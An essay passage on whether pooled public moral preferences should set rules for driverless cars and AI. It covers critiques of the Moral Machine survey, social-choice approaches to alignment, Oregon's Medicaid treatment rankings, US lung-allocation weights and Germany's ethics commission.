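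The researchers looked most closely at the language-model data, from 2,387 people. The average vector, the lottery and the single fitted model each left some contributors worse off than a coin toss would have. A designer can always prevent this, because the coin toss itself leaves nobody below zero. Setting a minimum protected these people but lowered the average result, and higher minimums lowered it more.

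Almost all of that loss came from a few contributors whose preferences clashed with most other people's. Removing one of them from the data would have made everybody else better off. So a minimum that protects a mistreated minority also gives great influence to anyone with sufficiently unusual views. A designer cannot tell from the calculation whether a given outlier belongs to a mistreated minority or just has unusual views.

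A minimum would also fail to protect people with prohibitions. In the example of the three emergencies, each contributor has a positive total and does better, by their recorded weights, than with a coin toss. The minimum would therefore protect none of them, although all three reject the rule.

Designers could instead pool judgements about whole policies. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes an experiment in which countries are the voters and the candidates are 100 randomly generated policies, each a list of 24 weights. One version compares each country's choices with each policy's across 10,000 random dilemmas. The experiment comes closer to a vote on a finished rule than anything in the original prototype. But each country's vote still comes from weights fitted to its residents' answers about single crashes, so it can reflect an objection to a policy only if those answers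 already contained that objection.

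## Arguments about votes by strangers and about cases turned into policy

A pooled rule is usually built from people's judgements about single crashes, but it is then applied to every crash of the same kind. Jaques considers that step the Moral Machine's deepest mistake, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". An act that is permissible for one driver in an emergency can be indefensible as a rule for every car.

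### From one crash to every crash

Suppose a car must hit either a baby in a stroller or an elderly man. If a human driver swerved away from the baby and killed the man, few people would blame her. Jaques asks what would happen if every car in a supermarket car park did the same. Children could run about as they liked, because the cars would always swerve to avoid them, even if that meant hitting an older person. Elderly people would soon learn to stay at home, so a choice that seemed right in one accident would, as a policy, take away their freedom to go shopping like anyone else.

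Jaywalking gives a similar result. In a single crash, it can seem fair to spare the person who crossed legally, because the jaywalker chose to take a risk. Jaques argues that making this a rule for all cars amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking, which nobody thinks a minor offence deserves. In places like Manhattan, pedestrians who never jaywalked might never get across the street. The opposite rule is no better, because if cars always avoided people in the road, even by swerving onto the pavement, the road would become the safer place to walk.

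Jaques concludes that street design has to change. Guardrails, well-placed crossings and clear sightlines would reduce the number of crashes in which a car has to choose, and a random choice might be a fair way to settle the rest. The Moral Machine's visitors could not suggest any of this because they could only choose which group would die.

The car-park argument depends on how often cars face such choices. Suppose a country has 10 million elderly people, and 50 crashes a year force a car to choose between one of them and a child. Choosing at random would kill 25 elderly people a year on average, and always sparing the child would kill 50. Each elderly person's yearly risk of dying in such a crash would rise from 2.5 to 5 in a million, which would deter hardly anyone from going to the shops.

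Jaques could answer that the rule would make these crashes more common, because children would become careless. Cars also distribute risk when nobody crashes, and the Moral Machine team, writing in Behavioral Scientist, call this issue highly critical. A car that always gave children a little more room and elderly people a little less would apply the rule on every journey. Even if the extra risk stayed tiny, an official rule that the old die first might be wrong because of how it ranks people.

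The comparison with a death penalty is less convincing. A state that executes someone could have let them live, whereas in these dilemmas somebody dies whatever the car does. One can think that the person who created the danger should bear it without thinking that he deserves to die. The rule would still be crude, because the car cannot distinguish a reckless adult from someone running after a lost toddler.

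Jaques also rejects any rule based on a personal feature such as wealth, fitness or age, though age may be an exception. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes the bioethicist John Harris's "fair innings" argument, which holds that resources should go towards giving everyone a reasonable length of life. Harris first put that length at about 70 years, and Savulescu suggests that it might now be 80. Unlike a rule based on sex or class, a policy of this kind would protect almost everybody for most of their lives and then stop, so it would favour the same people that it later disadvantages.

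But a fair-innings rule differs from the rule that the Moral Machine's answers would produce. It gives no reason to spare a 20-year-old over a 40-year-old, since neither has had a fair innings. The argument for it is also about sharing out resources, and many people think that running someone over is worse than failing to treat them. Anyone who wants cars to take account of age would need to defend that as a policy, and cannot do so just by citing millions of answers about single crashes.

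### Would a better question be enough?

The surveys described earlier give mixed evidence on whether contributors would change their answers if asked about the policy. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars in general to treat children and the elderly equally, as Jaques would hope, but a narrow majority wanted cars to favour people who obey the law. Neither answer shows what participants would say after thinking about car parks and Manhattan traffic.

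A small formula shows what single-case questions miss. The proof that averaging respects unanimity assumed that people judge a rule by adding up their scores for all the cases it covers. Jaques's examples suggest that a contributor's value for a rule is closer to

$$V(\text{rule})=\sum_{c}s(c)-L$$

where *s*(*c*) is the contributor's score for what the rule does in case *c*, and *L* is the harm that arises because everyone knows the rule and adapts to it. Suppose a contributor gives 1 point each time a car spares a child instead of an elderly person, and this happens five times a year in her town. She also subtracts 20 points if the town's elderly people become afraid to go out. The rule then scores 5 − 20 = −15. In a single crash there is no rule for anyone to adapt to, so *L* is zero and she sincerely chooses the child.

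If every contributor thinks as she does, they will all choose the child in every dilemma and all reject the resulting policy. A larger sample or a better aggregation rule would not help, because *L* does not affect any of the answers. Asking about the policy would help, so to that extent the problem is the question, and pooling answers to a different one could still work. Jaques, who ends the paper by asking whether somebody could design an equally entertaining game about policies, seems to agree.

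Such a game would be much harder to design. To judge a policy, contributors need to know how often it would apply and how people would respond to it, and a drawing of a crash cannot show either. They would also have to judge the whole policy at once. Asha, Ben and Carol voted on general clauses, not single crashes, and still passed a rule that none of them could accept. No rewording would meet Jaques's separate objection that people's preferences do not show what they ought to prefer, which is partly why constitutions protect minorities.

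### Strangers as judges

Suppose a woman in Lyon played the Moral Machine on her phone in 2016, and years later a car in Phoenix applies a rule pooled from players' answers and kills a man. Her answers had no consequences for her, and she never had to explain them. She knew nothing about the man and will never hear of the crash. His family cannot find out who contributed to the rule, so they cannot argue with those people.

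Strangers voting on who dies meet some of the requirements we set for a good judge, who should have no stake in the case and should not know either side, even if the method sounds terrible. Distance also doesn't always change what people think is right. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, people still approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers when they imagined a co-worker or their own child beside them, although many were reluctant to buy one. A survey of onlookers may therefore record people's moral opinions fairly well without showing that the people affected by a rule would reject it.

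Many people trust juries with decisions that can ruin a life, even though jurors are strangers too. In English and American criminal trials, jurors normally give no reasons for their verdict, and nobody can punish them for it. But they hear evidence about the actual defendant from both sides, and then argue with one another. A judge tells them what the law is, and a convicted defendant can appeal. Jurors also apply a law that somebody else wrote to one case, whereas the Moral Machine's contributors would in effect be writing the law.

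Juries often have to be unanimous or nearly so. If three-quarters of people would spare the younger group, 12 people chosen at random would all agree to do so before any discussion only about 3% of the time. A court can demand so much agreement because it can fall back on not convicting. A designer could do the same by making the car brake in its lane unless nearly all contributors agreed on something else.

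Another defence of votes by strangers draws on *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Contributors may seem to be in a similar position because they do not know who will be in a future crash. But a person behind the veil is impartial because she could turn out to be anyone affected, including the victim, whereas an onlooker is impartial, if at all, because the dilemma will not affect her.

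The difference matters more for some choices than for others. Suppose a car must kill either one passenger or five pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of dying is one in six if the car kills the passenger and five in six if it kills the pedestrians, so you would want it to save the five, as most survey respondents do. If the car must kill either an executive or a homeless person, and you are equally likely to be either, your chance of dying is one half whichever it kills, so you have no selfish reason to consider status. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would care most about the worst-off, which would have given him a strong reason to exclude status. Yet visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare the executive.

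Age is less clear. Suppose a child has 70 years left to live and an elderly man has 10. Behind the veil, where you have an equal chance of being either, you lose five years on average if the child is spared and 35 if the man is. Somebody who cared only about years of life would favour the child, unless the effects that Jaques describes outweighed the gain. The veil therefore supports only some of the visitors' choices, and we cannot assume that a stranger's answer has already passed this test.

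#### Who answers for the result

Anonymity in elections protects voters from bribery and threats. Voters do not have to justify their choices because the officials they elect are the ones who must justify decisions. A pooled crash rule may have no official who has to justify it. The average vector in Noothigattu and colleagues' prototype combines the answers of 1.3 million people, none of whom decided what it should be. An engineer who installed it could say that he was only doing what the public wanted.

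In a talk titled *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the philosopher Hubert Etienne warned that theories of computational social choice are a great danger to democracies. His paper with the same main title, as summarized by Rigley (2022), argues that machines are not moral agents, so the chain of responsibility breaks when they make ethical decisions. A machine cannot take the blame, but the company that chose the survey, fitted the model and sold the car can. Pooling preferences makes responsibility easier to evade, but a law could still make that company liable however many people contributed.

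A rule that comes from a survey may be harder for a victim to contest than one set by an official. If an official decides that cars should favour children, an elderly man's family can challenge her reasons in court. If the rule comes from a survey, the family can challenge the sample or the statistics, but the contributors gave no reasons to challenge. In the kidney interviews described earlier, people often made the same choice for different reasons, so nobody can reliably work out the contributors' reasons afterwards from their choices.

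### Preferences about how others are treated

Even a perfectly accountable survey would face an objection from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished people's *personal* preferences, about what they get themselves, from their *external* preferences, about what others get. He argued that a government that justifies a policy by how many preferences it satisfies should not count the external ones.

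One of Dworkin's examples is a scarce medicine. Suppose a black patient needs it more than a white one, so that it is worth 10 points to him and 6 to the white patient. On personal preferences alone, the black patient should get it. Now add 100 healthy racists who would each get 0.1 points of satisfaction if the white patient received it. The total for the white patient rises to 16, and he gets the medicine. The calculation treats everyone's preferences alike, but the black patient loses because others think he matters less. Dworkin objected to counting even kindly external preferences, because they make a person's share depend on how much others like him.

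The Moral Machine collected almost nothing but external preferences, because its visitors were not asked to imagine themselves in the crashes. Personal preferences would be simpler, since nearly everyone in a crash wants to live. A car that gave each of those wishes equal weight would save the larger group and ignore age, sex and status. Discarding external preferences would remove the most disturbing parts of the pooled rule, but it would also make the survey unnecessary.

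The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in 1979 that counting external preferences does not count anyone twice, because each onlooker still has only one preference on the matter. If Hart is right, the racists' preferences are objectionable because they are racist, not because they concern other people. The wish that a car should save five strangers instead of one is also external, and few people would want a designer to discard it. A designer persuaded by Hart would have to exclude preferences based on what they imply about people's worth, which requires a moral view that cannot come from the survey.

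One could also avoid Dworkin's objection by treating the answers as judgements. The designer would then be trying to learn from onlookers what is right, rather than to give them what they want. That is a more respectable aim, but the designer would need some reason to think that their judgements are good.

### Four objections with different premises

Etienne denies that such judgements are good enough. In Rigley's summary, he holds that combining "individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". People who click on a picture are reacting, whereas ethics advances when people argue and change their minds. The claim about combining beliefs is too strong as a general claim about crowds, because poorly informed voters can be very accurate together when the conditions of Condorcet's theorem hold. But the theorem does not supply reasons for the crowd's answer, and it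 assumes that there is a right answer.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) denies that cases like the trolley problem have a clear solution, since philosophers construct dilemmas not to have one. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while writing about abortion, because readers were less likely to have firm views about trolleys. Most people would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the same five. The puzzle is to explain the difference. According to LaCroix, such a case supports only the conclusion that if you have these intuitions, then a certain principle explains them.

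LaCroix objects to using dilemmas as *benchmarks*, which are datasets with a method of scoring how well a system performs on them. An image classifier that scores 85% has identified 85% of the pictures correctly, whereas a car that scored 85% on the Moral Machine would have agreed with most respondents 85% of the time. Calling that score a measure of ethics treats a fact about opinion as a fact about morality. LaCroix considers the reply that there are no objective moral facts, so public acceptance is the best available measure. LaCroix grants this but says it misses the point, because researchers often believe they are measuring something more. A manufacturer could then advertise a car as ethical when its choices only matched what most respondents preferred.

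This is a good objection to the label, but it does not show that a designer should ignore the survey. If a dilemma has no right answer, a designer who follows the majority has not got it wrong. Some of the Moral Machine's questions are also not dilemmas in LaCroix's sense, since most people do not find it hard to choose between a child and a cat. But if LaCroix is right, we cannot expect even a very large crowd to discover the answer to the hard cases.

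Harris's objection would apply even if the crowd were well informed and the questions had right answers. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), he argues that discovering what the public prefers does not give anyone permission to program cars accordingly. Agreement among bystanders does not license anyone to kill a person who never agreed. A defender could point out that every road law exposes people to risks they did not individually accept, but a legislature has an authority to make such laws that a website lacks.

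Nagler and Helbing, in a comment on the Moral Machine paper, start from the equality of persons, on which many constitutions and human rights depend. They argue that a poll should not decide whether children come before the elderly, because equality is a more fundamental principle than any vote. Most of the people Bigman and Gray surveyed would agree with that principle, but Nagler and Helbing think it would hold even if most people rejected it. They propose that machines choose at random and give everyone the same weight.

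They also argue that favouring a group weakens the incentive to make everyone safer. Suppose that 100 crashes a year force a car to choose between a rich person and a poor one. If the car chooses at random, about 50 of each die, and halving the crashes would save 25 rich people and 25 poor ones. If it always spares the rich, halving the crashes would save 50 poor people and no rich ones, so the rich would have less reason to pay for better brakes.

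Choosing at random is harder to defend when the groups differ in size. Tossing a coin between one person and five would kill three people on average, whereas always saving the five would kill one. A lottery that drew one of the six at random and saved that person's group would kill about 1.7 on average. One could argue that all three methods give everyone the same weight, so Nagler and Helbing's principle excludes favouritism without determining what the car should do.

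These critics start from different premises, so a designer who answers one may not have answered the others. Giving contributors more information and time to deliberate would partly satisfy Etienne, but it would not give them the authority that Harris thinks they lack, or let them vote away the equality that Nagler and Helbing defend. *Machine Ethics* argues more broadly that ethics does not consist in copying the majority, and points out that parents would be outraged if a school taught children to do whatever most people do.

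### Advice to policymakers

The Moral Machine team can accept much of this, because they do not want engineers to code the survey's answers into cars. In Behavioral Scientist they describe a more modest role for crowdsourcing, alongside the opinion polls and public comments that governments already use. Polls are expensive and reach only people willing to respond. Public comments come mostly from people and organisations with a strong interest in a regulation, which may be too technical for others to follow. A website that people enjoy using can reach millions more.

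The researchers think officials need to know what the public thinks, whether or not they follow it. If experts disagree, officials could use public opinion to decide. If officials reject a popular view, as a German commission did by ruling out distinctions based on age, they can prepare to explain why. The researchers acknowledge that their scenarios were simplified and left out any uncertainty about who would die.

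This reply works well against Harris and LaCroix. An official can use a survey as evidence of public opinion without treating it as permission. The reply also gives the victim's family somebody to hold responsible. It fits the voting-based prototype less well, because there the averaged answers do determine who is killed, although the system is only a proof of concept. LaCroix points out that the paper proposing this system shares three authors with the Moral Machine paper.

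Nagler and Helbing doubt that majority preferences would serve only as advice. They accept that Awad and colleagues warned against blindly following these preferences, but expect politicians to feel pressure to follow them anyway, and note that carmakers already pay attention to opinion polls. Freedman and colleagues' kidney simulations also showed that breaking ties can be more than a minor role.

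Jaques's objection also still applies, because advice based on the wrong question can mislead its recipient. An official who learned that visitors spared the younger group three times out of four might conclude that the public wants cars to favour the young, even though those visitors had never considered that policy. The team criticise opinion polls for not revealing why people hold their views. Their own experiment usefully identifies which features of a crash affect people's choices, but it does not reveal why people make them either.

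Officials would also need to decide which preferences to take seriously. Awad and colleagues suggested starting with the three strongest, which favour humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* objects that the strongest preferences differ between regions. In the Moral Machine's eastern cluster of countries, the preference for the young was weaker than the one for people crossing legally. In the southern cluster, the preference for people of high status was nearly as strong as the one for the young, so an official there who relied on strength alone would have almost as much reason to act on it.

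The alternative is to test public preferences against moral principles and revise both until they fit together, which philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in simulated traffic, notes that several researchers now favour "hybrid" methods, which combine ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. These methods could filter out a preference for killing homeless people. But they also give whoever filters the preferences considerable power, so officials would have to publish what they rejected and why.

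### Moving the moral choice into the procedure

Filtering is one of many moral decisions that someone other than the contributors has to make. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that pooling people's views never removes such decisions but moves them into the procedure, where they are harder to see. Kevin Baum, the first author, builds on the similar argument by Seth Baum described at the beginning.

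They divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. In *evaluation*, the machine identifies the morally relevant features of each option and judges how good or bad they make it. In *assessment*, it determines which options are permissible. In *decision*, it selects one of the permissible options. Their example is software that must decide whether a social media site should remove "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. The table shows how three features might count for or against each option.

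| | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historically important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the photograph | for | neutral | against |
| Leave it online | against | for | for |

Leaving the photograph online has two points in its favour and removing it has one. If the software requires at least two points in favour to permit an option, it may only leave the photograph online. If a single point against an option is enough to forbid it, the software may do neither, and must ask a human or choose the less objectionable option. The facts and judgements are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the designer's rule for turning judgements into permission. That rule also determines whether a prohibition is absolute or can be outweighed.

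The designer could ask the public to vote instead, but would have to decide who may vote and whether they vote on the photograph, the features or the threshold. Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions may not be the public's to make. If someone believes that nudity is wrong and wants her phone to block it, a rule based on the combined preferences of millions of other users would override her on a matter that concerns only her. They suggest that in public systems a doctor or a representative of the people affected might have a veto, though Sen's paradox shows that such rights can conflict with unanimous preferences.

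These arguments call for designers to state the moral assumptions behind a procedure, and to let people challenge its decisions and correct the procedure. They do not conclude that designers should stop pooling moral preferences.

Baum and Slavkovik present this as a disagreement with *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). Conitzer also led the 2017 paper which suggested that moral mistakes might cancel out. *Social choice* is the study of how to make collective decisions, and *alignment* means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. Conitzer and colleagues point out that companies which train AI systems on many people's ratings are already combining those people's preferences, usually without saying how. A designer who declines to choose an aggregation rule will therefore still be using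 one, possibly a bad one.

They expect a deliberate choice to be fairer, because it would take more people's views into account, and generally more accurate on questions of fact. They also expect more people to accept the system. The claim about accuracy is more cautious than the 2017 claim because it concerns truthfulness, not morality.

One of their own examples helps Baum and Slavkovik's case. 23 voters rank three options.

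| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. *Instant runoff* eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Ranked pairs* ignores the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, so B wins. Each option wins under a reasonable voting rule, so whoever chooses the rule determines the winner.

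Conitzer and colleagues would answer that this is why designers need the theory. It can show which rules have faults such as letting near-identical options split the vote or rewarding people for lying. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later research, takes the same view and describes alignment as partly a search for fair principles for including people's different values. But the theory does not settle which faults matter most. Conitzer and colleagues also leave open whether every contributor's answer should count equally, since some may have more experience or may be repeating others' views.

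Their proposals address several complaints about votes by strangers. Ideally, they would consult everyone a system affects. Where that is impractical, they suggest a panel chosen to represent those people, as in a citizens' assembly, with others speaking for small children and animals. They also describe a design in which contributors justify their rankings using a list of principles. For driverless cars, pedestrians, passengers and elderly shoppers would help write the crash rule and give reasons that others could dispute.

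Such a panel would be much better than anonymous clicks, especially if its members considered whole policies. Someone would still have to write the list of principles and decide whether one member's prohibition could block a rule that the others supported. Conitzer and colleagues call for transparency and accountability in combining people's views, but do not say who should be accountable for these choices.

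## Governments that used or refused pooled preferences

Public officials have to consider who is responsible for a rule, because the people it affects can complain to them, sue them or vote them out. Oregon once used a public survey to help rank medical treatments, and the US transplant network consulted patients and the public about who should get donated lungs. Germany decided that some preferences about driverless cars should not count, however many people hold them.

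### Oregon's list of treatments

In the late 1980s, Oregon's legislators wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, to more people by paying for fewer kinds of treatment. In 1989 they created a Health Services Commission of 11 volunteers, five of them physicians, to rank treatments by importance. The legislature would fund treatments from the top of the list down until the budget ran out, and could not change the order.

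The Oregon Health Services Commission ranked condition-treatment pairs, such as surgery for appendicitis. It gathered public values at 12 hearings, at about 50 community meetings and through a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians. The commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) explains that the survey was based on an existing scale, which asks people to rate symptoms and limits on what a person can do. The answers provided weights for scoring any state of health from 0 (death) to 1 (full health).

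Each pair then received a priority rating:

$$\text{rating}=\frac{c}{Y\,(Q_{\text{treated}}-Q_{\text{untreated}})}$$

Here *c* is the cost of the treatment, *Y* is the number of years its benefit lasts, and the two *Q*s are the patient's expected state of health with and without it. Clinicians estimated the likely outcomes, and the public's answers affected only the *Q*s. A low rating meant that the treatment cost little relative to the health it produced, so it ranked high on the list.

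The commission released a draft in May 1990. DiPrete and Coffman, officials who worked on the plan, say in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the draft conflicted substantially with the judgement of every commissioner. It ranked treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. In a 1991 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, David Hadorn, a physician who had advised the commission, published the figures behind the most notorious rankings.

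| Treatment | Gain in health | Years it lasts | Cost | Rating | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | 117.6 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | 117.8 | 372 |
| Splint for a jaw joint | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | 122.2 | 376 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | 122.5 | 377 |

Appendicitis can be fatal, as can an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. By these figures, removing an appendix did about 145 times as much good as capping a tooth but cost about 151 times as much, so the two ranked almost level. If the money had run out after line 372, Oregon would have paid for capping teeth but not for appendicitis surgery.

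### Values, data or formula?

The pooled answers are little to blame for that comparison. The gain of 0.97 for appendicitis surgery is nearly the whole distance from death to full health, so no survey could have made it much larger. A different answer about toothache could have mattered, though. If the gain from a cap had been 0.04 instead of 0.08, its rating would have doubled to about 235, moving it far down the list. The same 0.04 error would have changed the appendicitis rating by only about 4%. Small survey errors therefore mattered most for minor complaints, which are also the hardest to place on a scale that extends to death.

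Bad cost data could have had the same effect. A cap costing $200 would have had a rating of about 617. The estimates of treatment outcomes were also uncertain, because most treatments had too little published research to use and the commission had to rely on clinicians' experience. Some experts thought errors like these explained the list's failure.

Hadorn argued that the problem was more fundamental, because people feel bound to rescue an identified person whose life is in danger if an effective treatment exists, even when the money would do more good elsewhere. Philosophers call this the *rule of rescue*. Someone who accepts it would not let a patient die of appendicitis to pay for 151 tooth caps, or for 300 if better data raised the number. Under the formula, enough dental work could outweigh that refusal.

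The rule of rescue may be a poor guide to ranking treatments. The commission had no particular patient in mind when it ranked appendicitis, and a defender of the formula could say that funding treatments in order of cost per benefit buys the most health for the money. But every line on the list eventually applies to a person in hospital, whose doctor would have to explain a refusal. Someone could also believe that preventing a death matters more than any number of repaired teeth, whether or not anyone knows the patient's name. Outrage at the list is consistent with either this belief or the rule of rescue.

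DiPrete and Coffman give a simpler explanation. A ratio of cost to benefit measures how expensive it is to remedy a condition, not how important it is to treat it. The law required a list in order of importance, but the commission calculated value for money. Better data would have moved individual treatments up or down, but a cheap, minor treatment could still have outranked an expensive one that saved lives, so most of the fault lay in the formula.

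The commissioners rejected the list unanimously, but the survey's respondents might not have. The respondents had described how bad various problems were, and nobody asked them about the resulting ranking.

### How the commission rebuilt the list

The commission gave up the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, which it ranked largely by what it had heard from the public. Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery, such as surgery for appendicitis, came first. Maternity care came second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery came third. Those that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category the commission ranked treatments mainly by how much good they did, then moved some by hand when their rank still looked wrong.

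The objection to this list was different and did concern the pooled values. Oregon needed federal approval, and in 1992 federal officials refused it on the grounds that the survey might have brought in prejudice against disabled people, in conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Suppose a treatment saves two people's lives, and one recovers fully while the other will use a wheelchair. If survey respondents score life in a wheelchair at 0.6, saving the second person counts for 40% less. A wheelchair user who thinks her life is as good as anyone's would reject that score, even if it accurately reflected what respondents believed. The new categories also ranked full recovery above survival with a lasting impairment.

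The commission did not think its method was biased, but it agreed to remove everything that came from the survey. According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal officials would accept only two factors as objective: whether a treatment prevented death and what it cost. With most other measures gone, the commissioners relied more on their own judgement, which brought many of the values Oregonians had expressed back into the list. Outsiders could no longer trace those values to survey results, but they could hold the 11 commissioners responsible.

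Most participants in the community meetings were helping to ration care that other people would receive. *The Oregon Plan*, an Australian review from before the scheme took effect, reports that 56% of participants worked in health care and fewer than 10% lived below the poverty line. Officials had expected the list to set a minimum for all Oregonians, but in practice it applied to people on Medicaid and a related programme for children.

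Oregon went on ranking treatments, and by 2007 the scheme had covered more than 1.5 million people. In 2006 the commission adopted a new formula, which multiplies a weight for each category by scores for how much harm the condition does, how well the treatment works and how often patients need it, and uses cost only to break ties. The State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology* notes that the commission had to adjust fewer than 5% of the lines by hand.

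### Points for donated lungs

Freedman and colleagues advised against using their experimental kidney scores in a real exchange, but the United States does allocate donated lungs by points. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, began designing a new scoring system for lungs in 2019. It chose six attributes:

- how likely a patient is to die while waiting
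- how likely the patient is to survive after a transplant
- blood type, height and other biology that make a donor hard to find
- being under 18
- having once donated an organ
- *placement efficiency*, or how easily the lungs can reach the patient's hospital

The network then asked people how much each attribute should count, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process (Alcorn, 2020, *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*). Participants saw two attributes at a time and said which mattered more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Software turned the comparisons into weights. If somebody thinks urgency matters three times as much as survival, and survival twice as much as efficiency, the weights are in the ratio 6:2:1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. Six attributes make 15 pairs, and people's answers are rarely this consistent, so the software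 looks for the weights that fit them best.

In all, 196 people took part, spending an average of eight minutes each. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of them, and the patient group, which included relatives and living donors, made up 31%. Only 5%, or about ten people, came from the general public. Minutes from OPTN (2020) show that two-thirds of the patient group had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had. People on the waiting list and their relatives made up 17% of the group, also about ten people. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

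Network staff told the lung committee that informed participation mattered more than a large sample, and Alcorn warns that the exercise was not an opinion poll. That is fair, but the network still had to decide how to combine the answers. Its main comparison gave six groups equal weight, so ten members of the public had as much influence as about 86 hospital professionals. This mattered because the groups disagreed. The existing score gave the risk of dying on the waiting list twice as much weight as survival after a transplant. Hospital professionals wanted 56 to 44, while the general public preferred 36 to 64, almost the reverse of the existing rule.

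#### What the officials changed

After seeing these results, the committee repeated the exercise. OPTN (2021) gives the committee's final answers. The table compares them with the participants' answers and the rules that followed.

| Attribute | Participants, 2020 | Committee's final answers | Rule from 2023 | Rule from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying while waiting | 18% | 29% | 25% | 23.6% |
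| Survival after transplant | 19% | 13% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Hard-to-match biology | 18% | 17% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 31% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Past organ donor | 11% | 4% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 6% | 10% | 15% |

The committee's answers were no closer overall to the participants' answers after it read their views. On four of the six attributes (urgency, youth, past donation and efficiency), its second answers were further from the participants' than its first.

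The rule the network adopted was closer to what participants wanted in some respects. It gave equal weight to urgency and survival, as they had on average, and 10% to efficiency. It also counted survival over five years. The exercise had asked about one year, which some participants had said was too short. But the rule gave people who had once donated an organ less than half the weight that participants wanted.

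The officials had a better basis than the participants for judging a complete rule, because they had analysts simulate four sets of weights, including one that put 40% on efficiency and another that put 40% on biology. Committee members could also enter their own weights into a tool and see how the order of candidates changed. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) presented the resulting proposal to the network's board, and the new score took effect in March 2023. The network used the same kind of exercise for kidneys in 2022, with 431 participants (OPTN, 2022).

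### When distance began to count for more

On 20 November 2025 the board raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and reduced the other weights proportionally. Participants had ranked placement efficiency last in 2020, and the committee ranked it second to last in its final answers. The board acted under an emergency procedure, so the public could not comment beforehand. The change took effect in May 2026.

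OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the reason. The federal agency that oversees the network had found that, since the 2023 reform, staff were giving more lungs to patients lower on the list and skipping those above them. The board expected that shorter distances and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the order easier to follow. This is a serious argument, because carefully chosen weights don't help a patient whom staff skip.

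Along with the increase of five percentage points, the board replaced the scale that converts miles into points. Under the old formulas, a patient 400 nautical miles from the donor received about 8.4 points for efficiency, and one 1,000 miles away received about 7.2. Under the new scale they receive 12.75 and 3.75, so the gap has grown from about 1.25 points to 9. For patients aged 12 or over, 9 points is roughly the difference between someone expected to live through the next year without a transplant and someone expected to live only about 100 days.

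A weight therefore means little until somebody specifies the scale it applies to. Alcorn reports that before the reform, analysts estimated that distance made up 81% of what decided who got a lung, based on a comparison between a patient at the donor's hospital and one 4,415 nautical miles away. At realistic distances the figure was far lower, although distance still counted for more than any other factor. People who gave efficiency 10% in the 2020 exercise had compared it with other priorities in general terms, so a designer could have used that weight and made distance either almost irrelevant or decisive, depending on the scale chosen.

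Both sides oversimplified the lung committee's position. The ISHLT (2026), an international society of heart and lung transplant professionals, quotes a unanimous committee vote to make no change until the network had watched the trend for longer. Minutes from OPTN (2025) record that the committee also voted nine to none, with three abstentions, for this version as the most responsible one if the board insisted on acting. Counting only the second vote would suggest that the members supported the change, when they preferred the old rule and were choosing the least bad replacement.

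The ISHLT strongly opposes the new rule. It argues that out-of-order allocation of lungs had already fallen back to its earlier level by the time the board met, and that the change could harm patients with type O blood and others who are hard to match. According to the board's minutes, simulations showed that most of the harm to type O patients and children could be avoided, but that short patients remained at risk. In a comment posted under OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the American Society of Transplantation accepted the reasons for the change and asked for close monitoring.

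The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, said nearly 350 people had used its website to send comments before the 3 July 2026 deadline. That is more than took part in the original exercise, but they were responding to a campaign and could use a letter template that took a minute to complete. The emergency rule expires after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently.

### Germany's prohibition

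Oregon and the transplant network let officials make the final decision after preferences were pooled. Germany went further with driverless cars by ruling out certain preferences in advance. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They heard outside experts and rode in experimental cars, but their account of their work mentions no public survey.

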